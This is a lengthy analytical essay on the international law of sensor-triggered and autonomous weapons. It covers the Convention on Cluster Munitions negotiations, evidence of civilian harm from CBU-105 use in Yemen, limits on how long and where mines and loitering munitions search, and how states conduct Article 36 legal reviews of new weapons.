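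More than ten delegations, including Mexico, Costa Rica, Honduras, Zambia, Nigeria and Austria, wanted no exclusion or would have preferred none. Several said they would still keep negotiating. Iraq, attending as an observer, gave the simplest reason, that no weapon is completely accurate or reliable. Lebanon co-sponsored a proposal to delete the clause but did not insist on it.

Venezuela said there was no proof that a munition meeting every condition could not still be indiscriminate, and asked for "hard evidence". Laos, where unexploded American submunitions still kill people decades after the war, said it would wait for more specific evidence. The Democratic Republic of Congo wanted states to reject technical conditions unless someone proved that they would prevent unacceptable harm. The record of the session contains no test data in reply. An inspector can check whether a weapon meets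 the conditions without knowing its error rate, as with the Ottawa Convention's definition of a mine.

Austria disliked abstract conditions written without knowledge of how future weapons would behave. It asked for language based on effects and a duty to report on new weapons and what they do. Malta supported the reporting duty. Morocco thought "point target" was too vague and also wanted the definition to reflect the effects of using the weapon.

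Other states thought the conditions were wrong. Spain called the limit on number arbitrary and doubted that self-neutralising and self-deactivating features would prevent unacceptable harm. Slovakia objected to requiring electronic mechanisms and pointed out that munitions with them could still fail. Finland was not convinced by limits on number or weight, because technology would change. Spain also had an interest in the outcome. Borrie reports that it had cluster munitions with electronic fail-safe mechanisms, which the draft would ban, and that it later led an unsuccessful attempt to have them exempted.

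Norway proposed the weight condition as one of several, all of which a munition would have to meet, and said it would prohibit most of the cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm. France fully supported the proposal. Borrie explains that France wanted an upper weight limit on submunitions that would leave its APACHE runway-attack weapon outside the ban. Norway had proposed both an upper and a lower limit, and the final text has both, with the upper limit of 20 kg in the general definition and the lower limit of 4 kg in the exclusion.

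Germany said the exclusion was meant to ban munitions for area targets and allow those for point targets, which is probably the best statement of what its supporters thought they were doing. Richard Moyes, whose later paper on target profiles is discussed above, represented the Cluster Munition Coalition in the negotiations. According to Borrie, Moyes argued that cluster munitions are defined by spreading explosive force across an area. That description fit nearly every weapon under discussion but not SMArt 155. Some campaigners were angry that their negotiators had accepted any exclusion, while the negotiators thought they had won a wider ban than they had dared to hope for.

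The ICRC took a middle position. It considered it essential that the conditions be cumulative, and it supported the weight condition because states might otherwise find ways to compensate for the limit on number. It also distinguished submunitions from anti-personnel mines, arguing that the harm submunitions caused came from particular characteristics and not from their inherent nature, and that any weapon can be used indiscriminately. But it did not treat the accuracy of the excluded weapons as settled, and recommended a commitment to review it, as Canada had suggested, and a requirement for states to report on it.

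In that session, nobody is on record as proposing a maximum rate of mistaken attacks or a test of whether the sensors could tell an army lorry from a civilian one. Four days later, 107 states adopted the Convention with the weight condition and the phrase "single target object". Its reporting article does not require parties to report on the accuracy of the excluded weapons.

### Duds in Iraq and Yemen

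The manufacturers' public claims are mostly about duds. Textron has said the Sensor Fuzed Weapon leaves "a clean battlefield", and Rheinmetall, one of the companies behind SMArt 155, has said its engineers took special care over unexploded ordnance. GICHD cautions that failure rates in combat are often much higher than manufacturers predict because of soft ground, vegetation, bad angles and years of storage.

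The first combat use came in Iraq in 2003. An American air controller who called in 16 CBU-105 bombs near Kirkuk later said the weapon had "a zero dud rate", in remarks that Textron published. Jenzen-Jones says evidence from real use clearly contradicts this. However, bomb-disposal specialists whom Jenzen-Jones consulted considered unexploded skeets far safer than other submunitions.

The evidence from Yemen is more detailed. A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces there in 2015, and Human Rights Watch (2015) identified CBU-105 remnants in photographs from Saada governorate in the north. By early 2016, the organization had investigated at least five attacks with the weapon in four governorates. None of the states involved had joined the Convention. The United States had supplied the bombs under a policy that allowed exports only of cluster munitions that leave no more than 1% unexploded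 "after arming". Buyers also had to agree not to use them where civilians were known to be present or normally lived.

At two of the sites, photographs show canisters that had fallen to the ground with all four skeets still attached. One site was a fort in Sanhan, near the capital, that the coalition bombed in May 2015. A guard reported at least 20 unexploded skeets, and a photographer later saw at least 11 canisters. Since each bomb holds ten canisters, at least two bombs must have fallen. If there were exactly two, at least a quarter of their 80 skeets failed. For 20 failures to be only 1% of the total, the coalition would have had to drop 50 bombs on the fort.

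The figures are rough because they depend on one guard's count. The phrase "after arming" also complicates the comparison with the American standard. According to Jenzen-Jones, a skeet cannot arm until its canister has released it with enough spin, so a skeet still attached to its canister might not count towards the 1%, even though the villagers would still have explosives lying among their houses.

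A resident of al-Amar, in Saada, reported seeing about 40 parachutes on 27 April 2015 and said some 15 small explosions followed over the next two hours. A skeet is supposed to destroy itself within seconds or become inert within minutes. If skeets caused the explosions, as the resident believed, either their safety features worked very late or something else set them off. But aircraft carried out dozens of other strikes in the area that day, so some of the explosions may have had other causes.

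### Strikes on the wrong thing

A dud is a failure of the fuze, so a count of duds does not show whether the sensors choose the right targets. A submunition that destroys a school bus would not be counted as a dud. Investigators can photograph and count the duds left on the ground, but to establish that a wrecked vehicle was attacked by mistake, they would need to know who was using it and what else the submunition passed over.

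American artillery in Iraq in 2003 also fired 108 SADARM shells, which carry two submunitions each and fall outside the ban. Jenzen-Jones cites two of the officers involved, who credited the shells with 48 vehicle kills, fewer than one for every four submunitions. The totals do not show whether the other submunitions found nothing, missed, failed or hit something else, or whether all 48 vehicles were military.

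The officers also said that commanders preferred SADARM to massed artillery fire for destroying stationary vehicles. This supports Jenzen-Jones's reasonable argument that if a few such submunitions replace a barrage, fewer explosions fall near civilians. The US Department of Defense argued similarly in 2008 that eliminating all cluster munitions could increase civilian harm, because armies would use more large single warheads instead. However, the comparison is with firing blindly into an area, not with a crew that can see which vehicle it is shooting at.

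The Yemen investigation documents harm to civilians, but in most cases it cannot establish what the sensors detected. On 12 December 2015 the coalition attacked al-Hayma, a port that the Yemeni coast guard and Houthi forces shared with fishermen and petrol smugglers. Witnesses saw two groups of about 20 parachutes, and the wind carried some of them towards a fishing village 1.5 km away. Munitions struck several houses. A woman lost part of her leg, and her four-year-old daughter and a 15-year-old boy were wounded.

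A skeet might have mistaken something warm in the village for a vehicle, or it might have destroyed itself over the houses. Jenzen-Jones says it is unclear whether a submunition that destroys itself still fires its projectile and, if so, in which direction. One man described an object that broke through his wall and exploded about a minute later. That sounds like a malfunction, because a skeet should fire or destroy itself before it lands. He and another witness thought the weapon had followed them, but Human Rights Watch says these weapons cannot detect people. In any of these cases, the wind had carried the search area from the port to the village, and no target profile corrects for wind drift.

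At al-Amar, investigators found six small craters in the main road about 100 metres from the village. Two or three people were wounded, and hospital staff said at least two were civilians. It was the weekly market day. The craters are consistent with skeets firing downwards at the road, but there is no public account of which vehicles, if any, were there at the time.

In the most telling case, which is also the least certain, several people in the area told Human Rights Watch they had heard that cluster munitions hit a military truck with a family inside, on a mountain road between Amran and Hajjah, sometime between May and July 2015. A local news outlet reported a similar incident on 21 May. A Saudi spokesman said that the coalition had used the CBU-105 only once, in Hajjah in April, "against vehicles" and not indiscriminately. If the story of the family is true, the sensor correctly detected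 a military vehicle, as designed, but could not detect the passengers.

The war in Ukraine should eventually provide much better evidence. When Jenzen-Jones wrote in October 2021, nobody had used SMArt 155 or BONUS in combat. Since 2022, Ukrainian forces have fired both at Russian vehicles. Much of what the public has seen is video that the Ukrainian side chose to release, and a military unit has little reason to publish a miss or an attack on a civilian car. The clips show that the submunitions can find and destroy armoured vehicles in combat, but measuring how often they fire at something else would require a record of every release, including those in which the sensors found no match.

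None of these weapons appears to have a published error rate, from test ranges or combat, for mistaking other vehicles for targets. Manufacturers and armies presumably have such figures, since nobody could set the threshold without them. The reporting duty that Austria and the ICRC wanted in 2008 would have given parties to the Convention a reason to publish them.

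## How long and over what area one decision to attack can hold

Armies publish little about how often their sensors pick the wrong target, but a commander can still limit where a weapon searches and for how long. These limits matter because the weapon strikes some time after a person has judged the area, and sometimes in a different place. Suppose an officer finds that only army lorries use a certain track and has anti-vehicle mines laid on it. A week later, a bridge on the main road collapses and civilian traffic switches to the track. The triggers still work as designed, but the officer's judgement that only army lorries use the track is now wrong.

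### When an attack begins

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves open whether an attack with a mine begins when soldiers arm it or when a vehicle sets it off. The ICRC takes the first view, while acknowledging that others disagree. Only people can make the assessments that the law requires, and nobody intervenes once the weapon is active, so people have to make those assessments beforehand. If the attack began only when a vehicle set off the mine, the duty to verify the target would arise when nobody was there to perform it. Amended Protocol II (1996) also supports the ICRC's view, because it applies several of the usual rules on attacks to the placing of a mine.

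According to the ICRC, whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. That person must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. An officer may be able to do this for a stretch of road for the next ten minutes but not for the next month, so using one weapon can be lawful while using another with the same classifier is not.

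A rough calculation shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. Suppose the officer sees no civilian vehicles on a road, but one passes at random every ten days on average. The chance that at least one has passed after t days is 1 − exp(−t/10).

| Time since the officer looked | Chance that a civilian vehicle has come |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 hour | 0.4% |
| 1 day | 10% |
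| 30 days | 95% |
| 120 days | Over 99.99% |

A mine that fires on any vehicle is as accurate on the thirtieth day as in the first hour, but by then the officer who decided to lay it knows less about who is using the road.

A larger area has a similar effect. Moyes notes in the Article 36 paper on target profiles that commanders will probably have less detailed information about a wide area or a long period than about a small area or a short period. A longer or wider search therefore brings more encounters with civilians and makes them harder to foresee. Any delay before the search starts adds to the problem. Moyes quotes a 2019 ICRC statement that legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time to the attack".

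Moyes also argues that the law's requirement to judge each attack is meaningless unless an attack has boundaries. Otherwise a government could call a month of strikes across a province one attack and make a single judgement about all of them. Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017) proposes that the boundaries be small enough for people to notice changed circumstances and adjust in time. Few unattended mines would meet that standard, however soon they expired, because nobody is watching for changes.

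### An hour at sea

Article 1 of *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) prohibits laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

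All three rules take effect when a weapon leaves the situation its user assessed. An anchored mine stays in the water its user chose until the cable breaks, but a drifting mine may float into a shipping lane the user never considered. The one-hour limit starts when the user loses control of the mine, not when the mine is laid, so the drafters were limiting how long it could act without anyone in charge of it.

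The convention is much vaguer about anchored mines that stay in place. Belligerents must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless "within a limited time", which the convention does not specify. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Article 2 bans laying contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a government could evade the ban by naming any second purpose. States that did not yet own suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible".

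The convention also applies only if every belligerent is a party, so if one is not, it binds none of them. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law. The convention does not strictly cover influence mines either, because its drafters wrote the limits for contact mines and navies later adopted other triggers.

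### Thirty days on land

The technical annex to *Amended Protocol II* allows no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a self-deactivating backup, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may remain after 30 days, and the backup must leave at most one of them working after 120 days.

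These standards cover mines scattered from a distance and mines laid by hand outside a marked area. Instead of limiting how long hand-laid mines stay live, an army can lay them in an area that it marks, fences and monitors, where they may stay live indefinitely. States could also put off compliance for up to nine years for mines they already owned.

Under the Protocol, an anti-vehicle mine scattered from a distance should, as far as feasible, stop working when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which the army placed it. This limit fits the commander's reasons better than a fixed number of days, since a mine meant to delay one column has no further use once the column has gone. However, it is harder for outsiders to check, and engineers have to set the mechanism before anyone knows how long the purpose will last.

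The 30-day limit does little to protect a driver who arrives in the second week. In the calculation above, a civilian vehicle almost certainly arrives before the mine expires. The ICRC therefore holds that self-deactivation alone does not satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The officer must still choose a place that will stay free of civilians for the whole month.

The two treaties also treat loss of control in nearly opposite ways. Under the 1907 treaty, a drifting mine had to become harmless within a set time after its users lost control of it. Under the 1996 rules, an army that loses a fenced minefield to enemy action is excused from guarding and clearing it, and the long-lived mines inside may legally stay live. The party that takes over the ground must then protect civilians from them as far as it can. These mines are therefore most likely to outlast the judgement that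 justified laying them when their users have been driven off.

### Searching from the air

A sensor-fuzed submunition searches so briefly that little in the target area can change before it finishes. BONUS searches a circle about 200 metres across in less than four seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 55 metres. Almost everything the sensors find was therefore already in or beside the circle when the search began. But the gunners' judgement of what is there is only as recent as their last information about the area, which could be, for example, three hours old when the shell opens.

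Loitering munitions can search large areas for hours. The Harpy is one of the earliest. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1980s mainly to locate and attack enemy radars, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a House of Lords inquiry.

The Harpy's target profile works well for distinction. The ICRC counts military radars as military objectives by nature, so a radar that was a lawful target at launch will probably still be one hours later. Some civil airport radars might match the profile, but they rarely move, and planners can check the search area for them before launch.

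The Harpy loitering munition homes on radar emissions, which do not show who is near the transmitter. An army might park a mobile radar in an empty field in the morning and beside a block of flats in the afternoon. The radar would remain a military objective, but attacking it would be unlawful if the expected harm to the residents were excessive. A more accurate radar classifier would not help, because the Harpy would have identified the radar correctly. Whoever launches it has to consider every place in the search area where a radar might stand. That may be practicable over open desert, but it would be very difficult over a city.

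The military advantage can change during the search too. The ICRC discusses loitering weapons that a force sends against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The force may assess each expected strike as part of the whole attack, but only if that attack is a finite event with defined limits. Once the attack is over, destroying one more radar may offer less military advantage, so a risk to the people in the flats that was acceptable during the attack may become excessive.

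Other munitions reduce these problems by keeping an operator involved in the decision to attack. Israel Aerospace Industries markets its later Harop as a weapon whose operator watches video from the munition and can call off an attack. Watts describes a similar arrangement for the American Switchblade 300, whose manufacturer says operators must approve each strike and can "wave off" the munition if, for example, a civilian enters the area. The operator then makes the final judgement moments before the strike, so the size of the search area matters much less.

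Watts cautions that no one can verify from public sources what an operator actually does when authorising a strike. An operator who approves every target the munition's classifier identifies adds little to the classifier. Research by Watts and Ingvild Bode on air-defence systems suggests that operators who had become passive supervisors sometimes lost their understanding of how the system was choosing targets.

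### Brimstone in Afghanistan and Libya

Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, can search a set area for vehicles with its own radar, though it is not a loitering munition. FlightGlobal reports that its designers intended it for use against massed formations of enemy armour. A pilot would fire from a safe distance, and the missiles would find their own targets. The guidance system could distinguish a main battle tank from a truck, according to Think Defence, a specialist website.

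*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) explains that the crew limits Brimstone's search before firing by entering the target's position, the points at which the missile starts and stops searching, and the point at which it destroys itself. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls the search area a "kill box". Mulholland, a squadron leader, reported 21 hits from 22 missiles in trials during 2005. That hit rate does not measure how often the missile would attack a civilian vehicle inside the box.

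British forces fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq needed a small precision weapon with a person in the loop to meet strict rules of engagement, according to Think Defence. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence ordered a version of the Brimstone missile with a laser seeker added, so that a person could mark the individual target. FlightGlobal describes the new seeker as a way to reduce the risk of targeting error and collateral damage. The new version first flew on operations in December 2008 and cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original.

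The self-guiding mode was first used in combat in Libya. Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* reports that on 15 September 2011 two Tornado aircraft fired 24 missiles at armoured vehicles near the desert town of Sebha. In the official statement *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, Major General Nick Pope linked the choice of a radar-guided salvo to the discovery of a large concentration of the former regime's armoured vehicles. He said crews in Libya and Afghanistan had until then fired Brimstone missiles one at a time with laser guidance.

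Think Defence says the attack destroyed eight vehicles. If that figure covers all 24 missiles, one vehicle was destroyed for every three missiles fired. Several missiles may have hit the same vehicle, and others may have found no target and destroyed themselves, but the published totals do not show whether either happened.

The setting at Sebha differed from that in Afghanistan because the crews had found a group of military vehicles and could aim the search at it. They chose the group shortly before the missiles arrived, though not each vehicle in it. This is much easier to defend than sending the same missiles to search a busy road for anything that might be a truck.

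The British government does not appear to have published a maximum area or search time for this mode. According to Forces News, the defence minister James Cartlidge told Parliament that the government's general policy is to require "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. He added that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapons. A crew could meet this policy by drawing a small box around a column it has just located, but it is less clear whether a large box around a district where someone reported tanks that morning would also meet it.

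The question still arises with weapons in service, such as the Brimstone missile, which arms the Royal Air Force's Typhoon jets. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) lists a fire-and-forget mode alongside the laser-guided ones. In October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said clearances were in place to support Brimstone's use on the Protector drone. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air-power analyst Justin Bronk says the first version, which experts believe Britain has supplied to Ukraine, can find and destroy vehicles within a grid that its operators assign. If so, Ukrainian commanders now decide how large the grid should be.

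### Can tight limits make up for a crude classifier?

Commanders can limit how many false targets a weapon encounters, even if its trigger is crude. If no civilian vehicle can enter the area, a weapon that fires on every vehicle will not strike a civilian one.

The earlier formula for the false target attack rate shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there is one false target per square kilometre. A weapon that attacks 1% of the false targets it meets and searches 50 km² would make 0.5 false attacks on average if it could keep attacking. A weapon that attacks half of the false targets it meets but searches only 0.1 km² would make 0.05. The second weapon makes a tenth as many false attacks, despite being fifty times as likely to attack each false target it meets, because it searches an area 500 times smaller.

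Moyes likewise suggests that cruder target profiles may need stricter controls on where a weapon operates. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, and almost always under supervision. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC wants a treaty to set binding limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area, in what situations and with how many strikes. Limiting the number of strikes reduces the damage when the user's judgement turns out to be wrong.

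Even strict limits on time and area do not prevent every error. A fence that keeps all civilians out does not protect a wounded soldier inside it. This is one reason the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, in addition to limiting where and for how long autonomous weapons can operate.

A time limit can be useful even if its length is arbitrary. The 1996 rules give anti-personnel mines 30 days to destroy themselves, and a laboratory can test whether they do, whereas governments could argue indefinitely about the 1907 phrase "limited time". Critics can still object that the limits are guesses. The 2006 declaration on anti-vehicle mines allowed 45 days rather than 30, and neither text bases its figure on evidence about how civilians move. Moyes thinks numerical limits on the number and scale of strikes are "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" and prefers general principles for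 now. But the commander's estimate of how many civilians will enter the area is a more dangerous guess, because no laboratory can test it in advance.

The situation around a weapon also changes, often because of the operation the commander is planning. An advance can push families onto a road that was empty when soldiers mined it. Fences decay and guards flee, as Moyes notes, and relying on them shifts part of the burden onto civilians, who have to keep away. The ICRC accepts that changes become more likely as the area, duration and pace of events increase. It would therefore limit all autonomous weapons to situations without civilians and require that users be able, as far as feasible, to supervise them and switch them off. Where users cannot do so, the weapon would need an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

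Such a mechanism partly answers the remaining objection, that users ignore limits. The United States sold the CBU-105 on condition that buyers did not use it where civilians were known to be present, yet investigators later found its remnants near Yemeni villages. Users have to keep such a promise every time they use the weapon, whereas a mine built to expire after 30 days will normally do so even if the army that laid it no longer cares about the limit. Limits on area are harder to build in. A Brimstone missile's crew sets the point where it stops searching, and can enlarge the search area by entering a more distant point within the missile's range.

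## What an Article 36 legal review asks, and what is known of reviews carried out

A state can also limit a sensor-triggered weapon before crews receive it, through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Reviewers may reject the weapon, ask for changes, or approve it only for certain uses. The Protocol does not prescribe a procedure, and no international body checks the results.

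Lawyers usually start with the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006). Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021) reports that the ICRC was updating the guide, and *Keeping up with conflict*, an undated Australian commentary in The Strategist, also mentions a coming update. The ICRC does not appear to have published a new edition by early December 2026.

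### What sets off a review

According to the ICRC, a state that makes its own weapons should review them at the design stage, again as it builds and tests prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review before signing and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. A weapon counts as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if the design is old.

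A state should also review a weapon again if it modifies the weapon, if new evidence emerges about its performance, or if the state joins a treaty that may affect it. An army that puts a new fuze in an old mine therefore needs a new review. A radar-homing munition is a harder case, because a technician can change what it attacks by adding an entry to its library of signatures. Adding a new kind of radar looks like a change of function. But no committee could meet for every library update, so reviewers would do better to approve a rule for what the library may contain. Weapons that learn from data make the problem worse, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) examines when changes in such systems should trigger a new review.

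Finland, Lithuania and Poland recently withdrew from the Ottawa Convention and plan to produce anti-personnel mines again. All three remain parties to Additional Protocol I, so their lawyers must now review weapons that the Convention's ban would previously have ruled out.

### The order of the questions

Reviewers begin with rules on particular weapons. If customary law or a treaty that binds the state bans the weapon, the review ends and the state should stop the project. The guide's list of treaties includes the 1907 convention on naval mines, Amended Protocol II and the Ottawa Convention. The guide predates the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which a reviewer in a state party would now have to add.

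If no specific ban applies, reviewers apply the general rules. One of these protects combatants by prohibiting weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Reviewers consider the size of the expected wounds, the likely death rate, and whether the design causes a particular disability or disfigurement. They weigh these effects against the weapon's military purpose. States agree that suffering with no military purpose is unlawful, and some also ask whether a different weapon would serve the same purpose. A mine that takes off a soldier's foot raises this issue even if a fence keeps all civilians out of the minefield.

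Another rule prohibits weapons expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Reviewers ask how far the damage would extend, how long it would last, and whether anyone could practically reverse it. Mines can keep farmers off their land for decades, but the damage must be widespread, long-term and severe all at once, and few minefields would qualify. The three questions in the American procedure cover specific bans, superfluous injury and indiscriminate nature, but not this rule. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, the United States appears to have persistently objected to it.

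For most sensor-triggered weapons, the decisive rule is the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Under the two tests described earlier, reviewers ask whether users can direct the weapon at a military objective and whether they can limit its effects. The ICRC wants them to examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether users can control its effects in time and space. They should also consider the danger it poses to civilians after its military purpose has ended, which is the main humanitarian objection to mines.

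The guide also lists proportionality, although commanders mostly apply it to individual attacks. Reviewers can still notice, for example, that a weapon with a very wide blast would be hard to use lawfully in a town.

A reviewer turns last to the Martens clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no other rule does. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can fail a review under the clause alone. The general rules already cover every weapon discussed so far, so a reviewer following the ICRC's scheme would seldom reach it.

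Some states go beyond what Article 36 requires. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, reports that Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering human rights law, because soldiers on peacekeeping missions may use their weapons for policing. Jevglevskaja doubts that this would add to the protection that the law of armed conflict already gives. British and Norwegian reviewers also consider law that is likely to come into force, so that the state does not buy a weapon it will soon have to scrap. A state following this practice when buying an autonomous weapon now would consider any law it expects to come from the CCW talks.

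### Expected use and the low bar

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says they need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. They should consider the weapon's design and also the doctrine, tactics and operating procedures that will govern its use.

On the usual reading, a weapon passes the test of distinction if its users could realistically use it lawfully somewhere. Jevglevskaja writes that Article 36 bars a capability that is inherently unlawful or "cannot be employed lawfully in at least certain circumstances". Few weapons fail this test. A mine that fires under any vehicle passes, because soldiers could lay it on a track inside a closed military zone. A drifting naval mine that stayed live indefinitely would probably fail, because nobody could predict where it would be in a month.

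Most weapons pass review, so the main result of a review is a set of conditions on the weapon's use. The ICRC says the state should write these into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. For weapons that automate part of the targeting process, Boulanin suggests restricting how long the weapon operates, in what environment, and against what types of target.

There are good reasons for keeping the bar for approval low. The phrase "some or all circumstances" implies that many weapons will be lawful in some places and unlawful in others, and a single verdict for all places would not record that difference. A much higher bar would also rule out rifles and artillery. The reviewer works years before the weapon is used and cannot know whether a bus will be on a particular road, but a commander may be able to find out. Rejecting a weapon can also increase the danger to civilians if the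 army uses massed artillery fire instead.

The main objection is that reviewers can easily slip from considering realistic uses to considering merely imaginable ones. A reviewer who wants to approve a weapon can always picture it in an empty desert. At a CCW meeting in April 2015, the campaign group Article 36 asked what guidance would ensure that forces use a weapon as intended, such as only for defence, if reviewers assume that they will and leave individual attacks to someone else. It also warned that governments often treat a weapon as proven legal because they already own it and no treaty prohibits it.

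Conditions on a weapon's use are also weaker than a rejection of the weapon. They bind the reviewing state's own forces, but a buyer may ignore them, as the remnants of CBU-105 bombs near Yemeni villages suggest.

Germany appears to apply a somewhat stricter test. According to Boulanin, it introduces a weapon only if there is a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" for lawful use. A weapon that could be used lawfully only in an empty desert would fail unless the army expected to fight there. This test is better, and closer to the idea of normal use, because it ties approval to what the forces plan to do. It would not require a state to reject every weapon that is dangerous in a city.

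### What lawyers need from engineers

*New capabilities in warfare*, by Backstrom and Henderson, starts from the premise that reviewing a weapon that recognises its own targets takes both lawyers and engineers. Engineers need to know the legal principles that govern the weapon's use, and lawyers need to know how forces will use it so that they can help write guidelines that allow for its technical weaknesses. Secrecy makes this difficult, because states often classify a weapon's details and divide them among compartments, and a lawyer may not have access to all of them. Backstrom and Henderson urge lawyers, engineers and operators to cooperate to overcome these barriers.

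One technique they describe scans an object with a laser and compares the result with stored three-dimensional patterns, using features as small as 15 cm from a kilometre away. Another of their examples is the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American loitering munition that could detect a T-72 tank, ignore it as a low-priority target, and keep searching until it found a mobile missile launcher. They presume that high-priority targets will be clearly military, which makes it easier to program the software to recognise them. But if the enemy were misusing ambulances as mobile command posts, it would again be difficult to distinguish military targets, since the sensor would be looking for ambulances.

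Backstrom and Henderson note that if software cannot recognise a class of target well enough to attack it, programmers could still let it alert an operator or another sensor while preventing it from releasing a weapon by itself. A reviewer could make that restriction a condition of approval. The condition should also specify what the operator has to check, because operators tend to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for contrary evidence, which Boulanin calls automation bias.

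Boulanin quotes Backstrom and Henderson's warning that no single pass/fail test can establish a weapon's reliability, because any measurement is "subject to statistical confidence bounds". Brimstone hit its target with 21 of 22 shots in trials, or 95%, but at the usual 95% confidence level that result shows only that the true hit rate was at least about 80%. A lawyer given a hit rate should therefore ask how many trials produced it and in what conditions.

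Distinction depends more on how often the weapon attacks false targets, and that takes many more trials to establish. Suppose engineers present a weapon with n false targets and it attacks none of them. They can then be 95% confident that its true chance of attacking one is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The earlier formulas turn this into a condition on use. The last column of the table gives the highest average number of false targets a search can encounter if the chance of a false attack is to stay below 5%, a figure used only for illustration. These values are for the worst case, in which the area contains no real target.

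| False targets presented, none attacked | Highest plausible chance of attacking one | False targets a search may meet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 51 |

Thirty perfect trials would thus justify a search only where the planners expect, on average, no more than half a false target. A weapon with 3,000 perfect trials could search an area where they expect up to 50, even if the two weapons were identical. The trials must also be independent and resemble real conditions, since 300 passes over the same parked lorry would show little about how the weapon would perform in a market town in the rain.

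Boulanin asks whether it would be enough for a weapon to identify the correct target 80% of the time, and rightly answers that it depends on the use, the target and the environment. But this figure measures only how often the weapon recognises real targets, and a trigger that fires on every vehicle would identify every tank. Reviewers also need to know how often the weapon mistakes other objects, such as buses and farm lorries, for targets. The ICRC's guide gives two examples of reliability data, failure rates and the sensitivity of unexploded munitions, which concern duds more than mistaken targets.

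Such evidence is expensive because engineers have to test the sensors, the software and the complete weapon separately, and Boulanin doubts that many states can afford it. He suggests that manufacturers could run tests under agreed conditions, that computer simulations could replace some trials, and that allies could cooperate. But states may not want to share their results, partly for fear of liability. A simulation also needs a realistic model of civilian traffic, the information planners are most likely to lack.

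### How states review, and what they publish

Most states probably have no review procedure. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine that did. Boulanin put the number at 12 to 15 in 2015, when Additional Protocol I had 174 parties. Jevglevskaja later counted at least 20, including Russia, Italy and Finland, which told the CCW talks that they comply with Article 36. Some governments may rely on reviews by the states that sell them weapons, although the ICRC says this is not permitted.

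The table sets out the procedures of seven states, mostly as the ICRC described them in 2006 and Boulanin in 2015. Some details may have changed since.

| State | Who reviews | Force of the finding | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Independent delegation appointed by the government | Advice, open to appeal | Unclassified documents on request |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre | Written legal advice | Not described |
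| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Recommendation | Decided case by case |
| Norway | Committee | Advice to the chief of defence | Not described |
| Australia | Head of the defence force's legal service | Review required before acquisition | Freedom of information law applies |
| Netherlands | Committee set up by the defence minister in 1978 | Not described | Not described |
| United States | Senior lawyer of the service that wants the weapon | Review required before a production contract | Accounts conflict |

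Sweden's review delegation dates from 1974 and was conducting two or three reviews a year in 2015. It relies on test results from the agency that wants the weapon, but can ask for more if those results are unscientific or hard to interpret. If a project fails the review, the delegation must urge the agency to change the design, consider an alternative or limit the weapon's use.

The United Kingdom set up its formal system in 1998, when it ratified the Protocol. The experts the lawyers consult must confirm the facts in the written advice, which a second lawyer then checks. Germany's steering group, which dates from 2005, includes technical and operational staff and does not have to rely on what the manufacturer provides.

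Norwegian reviewers must give particular weight to legal positions that Norway has taken internationally, so a statement Norway makes in Geneva about sensitive fuzes could affect its weapons purchases. Australia keeps a register with a copy of every review, and its review rules also cover modifications that troops make in the field.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it reviews its weapons under a policy that dates from 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. Lawyers carry out an initial review before formal development and a final one before the first production contract. They can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or reject it and list corrections that might lead them to approve it. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, but the general duty to review weapons comes from separate policies, and a definition of weapon systems that American military lawyers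 proposed in 2001 expressly includes mines. Any new mines that the services buy under the December 2025 memorandum should therefore go through a legal review.

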